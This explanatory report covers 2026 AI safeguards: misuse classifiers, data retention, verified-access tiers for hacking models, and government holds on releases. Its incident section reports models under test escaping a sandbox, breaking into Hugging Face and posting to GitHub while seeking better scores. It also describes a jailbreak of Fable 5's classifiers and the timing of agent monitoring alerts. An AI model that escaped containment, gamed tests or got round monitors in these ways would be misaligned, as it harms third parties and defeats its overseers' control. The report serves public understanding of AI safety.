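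Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped keeping it secret, and warned that users might see more false positives as a result. Fable's classifier had also flagged a question from another of Lambert's readers, who asked why so little research had followed a niche 2012 paper on reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error.

### Test scores and outside measures

Safeguards can also lower a model's scores, and they make the scores harder to interpret. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the switch from Fable to Opus appeared in a separate log entry, not in the answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that evaluators who wanted to know what Fable could do had to search the logs for answers that Opus had written.

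Safeguard settings can change a model's test score, as an invented example shows. Suppose Fable would solve 80% of the tasks in a test, Opus would solve 65%, and classifiers flag a tenth of the tasks. If flagged tasks fall back to Opus, the combined score is 78.5%. With the fallback off, they count as failures and the score drops to 72%. The 80% score is most useful to a buyer who doesn't work on sensitive subjects, while a security firm may learn more from one of the other two.

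The safeguards now cause only a small loss on at least one science test. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests AI agents on scientific work, Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. For hacking and protein design, however, Anthropic's table lists only the Mythos scores, such as 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. The public can't expect that performance from Fable, because its classifiers are designed to prevent it.

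None of these scores measures how often a safeguard blocks an innocent person. To measure this, an outside tester needs a set of requests that experts have judged harmless. SecureBio's 4.7% refusal rate for Astra is such a measure, but it covers only biology questions. Anthropic's figures for Fable are harder to judge from outside because they count fallbacks without showing how many were mistakes.

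### Thirty days of records

Many businesses had a different objection to Fable 5: Anthropic's new 30-day data retention rule. Some had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester reported that the new rule overrode those contracts for any traffic sent to the new models, and that customers could not opt out. They could keep their old terms only by staying with a less capable model. Ordinary subscribers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

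Anthropic wants the records because some attacks can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. If the company deletes each request as soon as it has checked it, it can't see that the attempts are connected. Records also help the company notice when someone is using a customer's stolen login.

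By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system has flagged something. Even if the reviewers are careful, this may be a problem for a bank or a law firm, because the law or a contract may limit who can see privileged legal documents, confidential financial information or drug safety reports. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify all its own customers and rewrite contracts.

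Forrester also worried that safety monitoring is close to potential government access, because the 30-day period matches a window in a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government. The matching number is weak evidence, since the order, as Forrester describes it, covers early access to AI models, which is quite different from access to customers' conversations.

Anthropic's remedy is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed in discussions with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that the discussions included every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Customers can hold both the records and the encryption keys, and any warning of misuse goes to their staff. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes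 a Wells Fargo security chief as saying that the bank keeps custody of its data while Anthropic runs the detection.

This arrangement should work well against a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, since the customer would want to stop them. It would probably offer less protection if the customer's own managers misused the model, because they would receive the warning. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who store the records themselves pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

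OpenAI tried to take advantage of the delay. In August 2026, it began testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes it as a way to find patterns of misuse across related conversations while keeping the promise not to retain data. OpenAI would receive only a narrowly defined safety signal. If either company's design works at scale, the loss of confidentiality from safeguards may be temporary, unlike the limits on professional biology.

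### Interrupted agents

Someone who gives an AI agent a long task may leave it alone for hours, so an unnecessary pause is more disruptive than it would be in a chat. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

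The monitor is more likely to pause a long task by mistake than a short one. If it wrongly pauses an agent once in every 2,000 steps on average, a 20-step task has about a 1% chance of being wrongly paused, and a 1,000-step task has about a 39% chance.

Suppose an accountant asks Astra one evening to reconcile a year of invoices, and the monitor pauses the task an hour later. In ChatGPT or Codex, the accountant may find a request for approval the next morning and can let the work continue, but a night of work is lost. If a company has built Astra into its own software through the API, the task stops, and the company's programmers need to have planned for that.

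These interruptions differ from a misuse filter's false positives because the monitor is also meant to protect the user. A person whose agent is about to delete the wrong records will be glad of a pause. But if nearly all the pauses are mistaken, people may start approving the agent's actions without reading them, and the review will stop protecting anyone.

### Where Fable 5.2 stands

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, five months after Fable 5. By then it had reduced the number of blocks several times:

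| Change | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Almost all requests blocked | Wide safety margin |
| After the June suspension | No change announced | Stricter filter, with more false positives in ordinary coding |
| August update | About 85% fewer fallbacks | No change announced |
| Fable 5.1 | August's improvement kept | About 60% fewer interruptions per session for some users |
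| Fable 5.2, November | About 40% fewer blocks than 5.1 | About 60% fewer blocks than 5.1 |

If the two biology reductions can be combined, about 9 fallbacks would remain for every 100 that occurred at launch. A user who got both cybersecurity reductions in full would see about 16 interruptions for every 100 they saw before. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic measured the changes at different times and on different traffic. It also based the Fable 5.2 figures on early tests in its own apps, so they may not hold for businesses that use the API.

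Pogorelec reports an overall fall of about 55% from Fable 5.1. If biology and cybersecurity accounted for almost all the blocks, that figure implies about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity. This is probably because far more people write software than study viruses, and ordinary programming often resembles security work. For example, a developer fixing a login page has to think about how someone might break into it.

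The remaining blocks mostly affect the same people as in June. Fable 5.2 still refuses penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directs organisations that need such work to Anthropic's verification programmes. For everyone else, cybersecurity requests still fall back to Opus 4.8, the same model as at launch, so the gap between Fable and its substitute has widened with each new version. Anthropic tells users on its help page to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks, and advises professional biologists not to rely on Fable for research.

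## Who can get a version with fewer restrictions?

With verified access, a developer checks who people are and what work they do, then gives the people it approves a less restricted version of the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run such schemes, mostly for people who defend computer systems.

### One attack at three levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels of access and showed how each handled the same request. In *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks for a proof of concept (a small working attack that shows a flaw is real) for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. A security team might want the attack to confirm that its fix works.

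With ordinary access, either the system flagged the chat or the model refused and offered safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable software versions. With Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's scheme for verified defenders, the same model wrote a deliberately vulnerable demonstration server, an attack on it and instructions.

The user then asks the model to test the attack on a live website, using a harmless command that reports the server's operating system. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access will only help check systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, breaks into the test server and returns the details.

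That second request doesn't prove that the user is allowed to attack the site. At the top level, OpenAI relies on what it knows about the customer and on the customer's promise to test only systems they have permission to test.

In May, the levels differed mainly in which requests the model would refuse, since OpenAI did not expect GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. By November, the top level also offered a model that was better at hacking. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms GPT-6 Astra on most hacking tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse.

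### OpenAI's Daybreak

TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 and added a more permissive tier in April, first for vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. By June, the scheme was part of Daybreak, a wider security programme that also includes tools for repairing code. In August, OpenAI divided access into Daybreak Blue, for defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for authorised attacks.

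Blue removes the classifiers around the model but leaves the model's own trained refusals in place. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0%. Someone with only Blue can therefore do little more advanced work with the model than the general public can, though Blue may still help a great deal with everyday defence, which this test did not measure.

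Individuals can apply only for Blue, which doesn't loosen Astra's safeguards. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets fewer refusals only on other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says it is working on extending fewer refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

### Anthropic's route from Glasswing to open applications

When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it initially gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It called the scheme Project Glasswing and promised up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026).

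In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many ran power, water, healthcare or communications systems. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

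Access by invitation could not grow fast enough to meet the need. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced hacking abilities. Even if the number is only 200,000, Glasswing had reached about one in a thousand of them.

Anthropic already had a separate Cyber Verification Program, which gave vetted defenders fewer restrictions on its Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October 2026, it expanded the program into three tiers, added Mythos models to all of them, and began moving Glasswing members into the highest tier.

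| Tier | Who may apply | Work it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing, writing attack code |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
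| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults applying alone | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing attack code; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

In the spring, individuals could apply to OpenAI for access, while Anthropic limited Mythos to selected organisations. Anthropic now lets approved individuals use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, which makes it the more open of the two companies on this point.

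### How an application works

Suppose an independent bug hunter, who earns rewards by reporting flaws in companies' software, finds that Fable keeps handing her work to Opus. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, she would go through these steps:

1. She applies for Defense Access from a paid account and describes her security work.
2. She shows a passport or other photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.
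3. She protects her account with multi-factor login. From 15 December 2026, she needs a type that a fake login page can't defeat.
4. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. If it turns her down, she can reapply after seven.
5. Once approved, she can use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models to analyse malware or confirm that a flaw is exploitable.

She still can't use Claude to build attack tools, because that requires Red Team Access. No tier allows extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, physical damage or attacks that knock a service offline. The biology safeguards stay on, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may sometimes block even approved work. To use her access to serve clients, she needs to join as an organisation and get separate approval.

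OpenAI has stricter login requirements. She would need a physical security key, and OpenAI would turn off password sign-in and the usual email recovery. If she lost every key and recovery code, she might lose the account.

A bank's red team, the staff who attack its systems to test them, has to prove more. Anthropic asks for the team's size and leader, evidence of the bank's security programme, and proof of skill, such as professional certificates or published research. The bank must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test, that it has checked its testers' backgrounds, and that they work on devices the bank controls.

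Approved users accept more monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals. Anthropic normally requires them to allow it to keep their data, and by default people may review what its automated systems flag. OpenAI added more identity and account checks for GPT-6 Cyber, and the model contacts OpenAI more often for high-risk requests.

In late October, OpenAI upset some Daybreak Blue users by telling them it would use data from personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Some feared that OpenAI would train competing products on their work. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, told Johnson that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse. The original message mentioned stronger safeguards, but it could also be read the way these users feared.

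### Access for biologists, and Google's approach

Biologists have fewer ways to get a less restricted model. Anthropic set up its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and IntuitionLabs (2026) described it as invite-only in September. Researchers can now apply, and Anthropic offers Mythos 5.2 to those it approves.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls. Applicants must also show that their research fits their institution's mission. Requiring applicants to belong to an institution is a more useful check in biology than in cybersecurity, because research on dangerous microbes needs a properly equipped laboratory, while a skilled bug hunter may need only a laptop.

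Google has relied more on giving selected cyberdefenders early access, as with Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, than on tiers with public applications. Google is also a Glasswing partner, so its security staff can use a rival's model to look for flaws in Google's software.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

By early June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

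SpecterOps, a security firm with early access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, said the model took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose to publish that testimonial, so it may not be typical. OpenAI also reports using GPT-6 to find at least 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The company says the software's owners have patched all of these flaws.

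Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching the many software flaws that Mythos-class models can find. According to CyberScoop, the Cloud Security Alliance and two other security groups concluded in a joint report that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term, because attackers with AI can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

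The people who maintain a program can easily fall behind. If a model produces 50 valid bug reports in an afternoon and a volunteer needs three hours to check each report and fix the bug, the volunteer has nearly four weeks of full-time work.

Verified access gives defenders a head start, but it helps much less if they don't fix the flaws in time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. By that estimate, those models could arrive as early as December, and they could find any flaw that defenders have reported but not fixed.

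Giving more people the least restricted models probably wouldn't speed up repairs much, because public models can already write patches. CyberScoop reported that people using Claude Security, a scanning tool that then ran on the public model Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Less restricted models can still help with triage, because they can produce working attacks, which maintainers can use to decide which reports to deal with first.

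### People without the right credentials

A freelance penetration tester cannot apply alone for either company's offensive tiers. A small testing firm can apply to Anthropic. If it lacks a recognised accreditation or similar proof, it must have been registered as a business for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply a recent report or client reference. These are reasonable signs of a real business, but they exclude some good testers who have just started.

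Students may struggle to describe professional security work they haven't done yet. Anthropic lets universities apply as organisations, which could help students at universities that take part. Self-taught hackers, who have long been important in this field, would have to apply as individuals and pay for a subscription.

Where an organisation is based also matters. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers local laws, the risk that someone will pass the abilities on, and the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are legitimate, but an engineer who protects hospitals can't change their country's laws. Anthropic reviews every applicant for the highest tier with the US government,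 so access for an electricity company outside the US depends partly on that government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, including abroad.

Small public services may qualify for a hacking model but lack the staff to use it. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) notes that critical infrastructure organisations have long been short of money, people and time for cyberdefence. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services. Organisations can also hire an approved security firm. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), the firm keeps control of the model and works with the customer on the findings. This may suit a water company with two IT staff better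 than direct access, although the company still needs the money to pay the firm.

Neither company's published rules give an approval rate, so outsiders can't tell how often honest applicants are rejected. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved that afternoon, but one case can't show what most people experience. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says high demand currently makes them take longer.

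### Companies as gatekeepers

Security firms compete partly on who finds flaws first, so access to the best model can be worth a lot of money. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also noted that selective access lets the AI companies make money from abilities they consider too dangerous to sell to everyone.

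Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells its own security product. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic does not yet accept applications from other firms that want to let customers prompt the model through their products. This restriction has a safety reason, since Anthropic would not have vetted those customers, but it also benefits Anthropic.

OpenAI answers the charge of favouritism by relying on objective identity checks instead of hand-picking who gets access. The company says it built its cyberdefence programme on "democratized access". This is a good argument, within limits, because a passport check gives a famous firm no advantage over an unknown researcher, and a company can repeat it for thousands of people.

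Passing the identity check doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI also weighs an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is much harder to judge objectively and probably favours large, well-known firms. The check also proves only who someone is, so a criminal with a genuine passport could pass it.

### Stolen and misused accounts

One of OpenAI's examples shows how useful an approved account could be to a thief. A user asked for a program that bypasses a Mac's password protection and decrypts Chrome's cookies, which can let someone take over the owner's online accounts. GPT-5.6 Sol refused even with Blue access, but GPT-5.6-Cyber helped.

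The risk grows with the number of approved users. If 200 organisations each filled all 75 places in Anthropic's Red Team tier, 15,000 people would have access. If one in 1,000 of them had an account stolen each year, that would be 15 stolen accounts a year. These numbers are invented, but a May 2026 article on thevergetoday.pages.dev reports that at least a few unauthorised parties have already got access to Mythos.

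Hardware keys and short-lived credentials make accounts harder to steal, and caps on users limit how many accounts there are. Anthropic enforces some rules through its software, which keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements. It trusts the organisation to follow others, such as running background checks on staff. An employee who turns criminal after approval would pass all these checks, so catching them requires monitoring.

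An honest customer's agent can also attack the wrong system. OpenAI therefore included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, to teach the model which systems it may access. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run such agents in isolated environments, away from sensitive systems and the open internet.

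## When have companies or governments held a model back?

Safeguards and vetting still let people outside the company use a model in some form. Several times in 2026, developers and the US government instead kept a model from the public altogether, or withdrew it after release.

| Model | Who held it back | For how long | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Never on general sale; 63 days until a public model of the same class | New safeguards, on Fable 5 |
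| Claude Fable 5 | US government | 19 days | A stricter filter and promises to the government |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Weeks | Talks with officials |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 27 days from the first warning to release | Stronger safeguards in training and in use |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Anthropic | No release planned | |

### Nine weeks without a public Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, said Mythos Preview could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that even the best human bug hunters would struggle to find. Opus 4.6, Anthropic's latest public model at the time,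 had found about 500 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

The bigger jump was in writing attacks. Anthropic took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the Firefox browser, all since repaired, and had each model try to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A thief who has only a list of flaws must still do a lot of skilled work to exploit them.

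Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he thought the caution was justified this time. He based this partly on evidence from people outside Anthropic, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel. Kroah-Hartman said the AI-written bug reports reaching open-source projects had changed from junk to real about a month earlier. Hardly anyone had Mythos Preview then, so most of those reports presumably came from weaker models.

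Anthropic wanted time for its Glasswing partners to repair important software and for its own staff to build safeguards for a public version. It planned to try the safeguards first on an Opus model, where a mistake would do less damage.

Graham expected other companies to release similar models in 6 to 18 months. That estimate was too long, at least for some tasks. That spring, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched a Mythos model on a 32-step attack.

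The value of withholding a model depends heavily on how soon a rival sells an equally capable one without good safeguards. If defenders know of 10,000 serious flaws and repair 200 a week, they will have repaired 1,800 after nine weeks. If the rival's model goes on sale then, attackers can use it to go after the other 8,200, even if the first company is still withholding its own.

The main drawback of holding back Mythos Preview was that the public could not use it for anything, including work unrelated to security. Anthropic also gave up sales and donated $4 million to open-source security groups, on top of the usage credits it promised its partners. On 9 June it released Fable 5, which had the same class of ability but used new classifiers as a safeguard. Graham said the company had never formally planned to sell Mythos Preview to everyone, so the public's loss may have been smaller than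 nine weeks of access to a finished product.

### The order of 2 June

A week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary review:

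1. Federal agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government choose those early partners together.

Developers can refuse to take part. The order also says that this section of the order does not authorise a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Axios reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, secured that limit because he feared "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies shape the rules to suit themselves (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

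The agencies had 60 days to design the review. When Anthropic released Fable 5, they had used seven of them.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, informed Anthropic by letter that he had placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which require a company to get a licence before supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The controls covered all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic.

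Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although Americans could in principle have kept access. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government acted on the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. Fable 5 had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to officials. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, writing that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' account in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

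Officials also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. One told Axios that the administration had first tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had not been serious enough about the request to fix the problem. Sources told the channel that the government had presented the release as the first test of the new executive order.

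People close to Anthropic give a different account. They say officials asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem, and that its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. Another person close to the company said the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. Nearly all the sources for these accounts are anonymous and have a side in the dispute, so it is hard to say who behaved worse.

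### How serious was the bypass?

The evidence on the technical question is better. Anthropic repeated the task with other models and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration attack. Kimi's result matters most for Lutnick's argument, because an American export control can't keep a Chinese model from Chinese military intelligence.

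The government's side described a much worse bypass. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Officials published no technical evidence for this, whereas Anthropic named the models it had compared. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The evidence favours Anthropic's account of how severe the bypass was.

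There was no agreed way to settle the argument at the time, which is why Anthropic proposed its severity scale for jailbreaks on 30 June. It drafted the scale with partners including Amazon, the company whose report had started the dispute. The Amazon bypass would probably score as follows:

| Criterion | Likely score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gained beyond existing tools | Low | Weaker models could do the same |
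| Breadth of tasks | Low | Anthropic found that it unlocked only routine defensive work |
| Ease of turning it into an attack | Uncertain | It produced one demonstration, which is some way from a real attack |
| Ease of discovery | Perhaps moderate | Skilled researchers reported it within days of the launch, but it was not circulating publicly |

These scores are estimates and did not come from Anthropic. The first criterion is the most useful in an emergency because someone can test it quickly by giving older models the same task. If the government had agreed to the scale in advance, a low score on that criterion might have led it to request repairs instead of imposing a ban.

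But the scale does not yet include a threshold for government action. Anthropic has promised an immediate response only to the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. A government might reasonably want to step in much earlier. It might also want someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

### A law written for goods

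Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that it applied, because customers use Claude over the internet and the model itself stays on its servers.

Reddie explains that the department might answer with the idea of a "deemed export", under which sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner counts as an export even if both people are in the same American office. The government might treat access to a powerful model the same way, but whether the law supports this is open to debate. Reddie also points out that open-weight models have so far not faced export restrictions because nobody can contain them after publication. The controls therefore applied to a model that its developer could monitor and switch off.

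The Commerce Department was able to remove the model from the world market in an evening. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases if the process is set out in law and is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, no developer could release a new frontier model. This is probably right, since testers keep finding ways past every system's safeguards.

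### What the suspension cost

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. The order had also taken Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to protect their systems. On 26 June, after two weeks, Lutnick restored access for a list of trusted American organisations.

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that paying customers had gone elsewhere in the meantime. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, warned that investors might doubt whether the company could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling out its models.

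Users were also worse off, because the stricter filter interrupted more harmless coding work. The filter added little protection from hackers, since weaker models could do what Amazon's technique unlocked, but it helped to end the ban.

Anthropic also promised the government early access to its future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for official tests. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The executive order had ruled out mandatory approval less than a month earlier, but the department had in effect required it under a different law.

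Many observers thought politics played a part in the order. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by telling federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Dean Ball, the policy analyst who had criticized Fable's hidden limits, said he couldn't tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security, but he called it "simply cartoonish" either way.

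The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought it on itself. "If you describe your product as a munition in every press release," he wrote, a government will eventually believe you. Anthropic's warnings in April make the government's alarm easier to understand, but they don't justify ignoring the evidence that other models could do the same thing.

### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

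The government was less strict with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. The Information reports that federal officials asked the company to stagger the release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company would start with a small group of partners and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

The wide release followed weeks of talks with officials, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). The delay was less disruptive than the Fable suspension because nobody lost a model they already relied on. But it was no more transparent, because neither OpenAI nor the government published the standard customers had to meet.

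Officials briefed selected companies in August, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that companies still didn't know how long a formal review would take or who would carry it out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of two models, one of them unreleased, in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The models found a flaw in another company's software, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data.

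The models were looking for information that would help them do well on the test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in afterwards, described the behaviour as score-seeking and did not think the models were pursuing a longer-term scheme. That is a little reassuring about the motive, but the motive doesn't change the damage to a company whose servers have been attacked.

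On another occasion, the same unreleased model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused the model after that incident and disclosed the incident the day before announcing its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Safeguards also hindered the defence. Hugging Face tried to use an AI lab's model against the attacking agent, but restrictions on the model's hacking abilities delayed its response team. It switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Fortune, 2026). A verified-access account might have avoided the problem, but only if Hugging Face had set one up before the attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI.

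### The Astra delay

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped all work in its research clusters that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it intended to release.

On 7 August OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. The company slowed Astra's development and told the White House, which had not required it to. Axios suggested this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on one of its models because of hacking risk.

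OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and says that securing its research systems caused "great cost and delays". It aims to send out alerts within 30 minutes. If an alert is top-priority, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false before they are expected to pause the work. An agent could therefore keep going for about an hour even if everyone met these targets, and the break-in suggests that this might be too long.

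OpenAI's largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), the company began releasing Astra, first to businesses, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI had not announced a release date before the warning, so users' extra wait may have been longer or shorter than 27 days.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause. To her, pacing AI development means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, was less sure the caution would last. He told Axios that this would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to check a model's alignment internally (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*).

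### Anthropic's pause and "Model 2"

In mid-August, Anthropic said it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. The statements are compatible because the first was about what its policy required, but the public got a misleading impression of how worried the company was.

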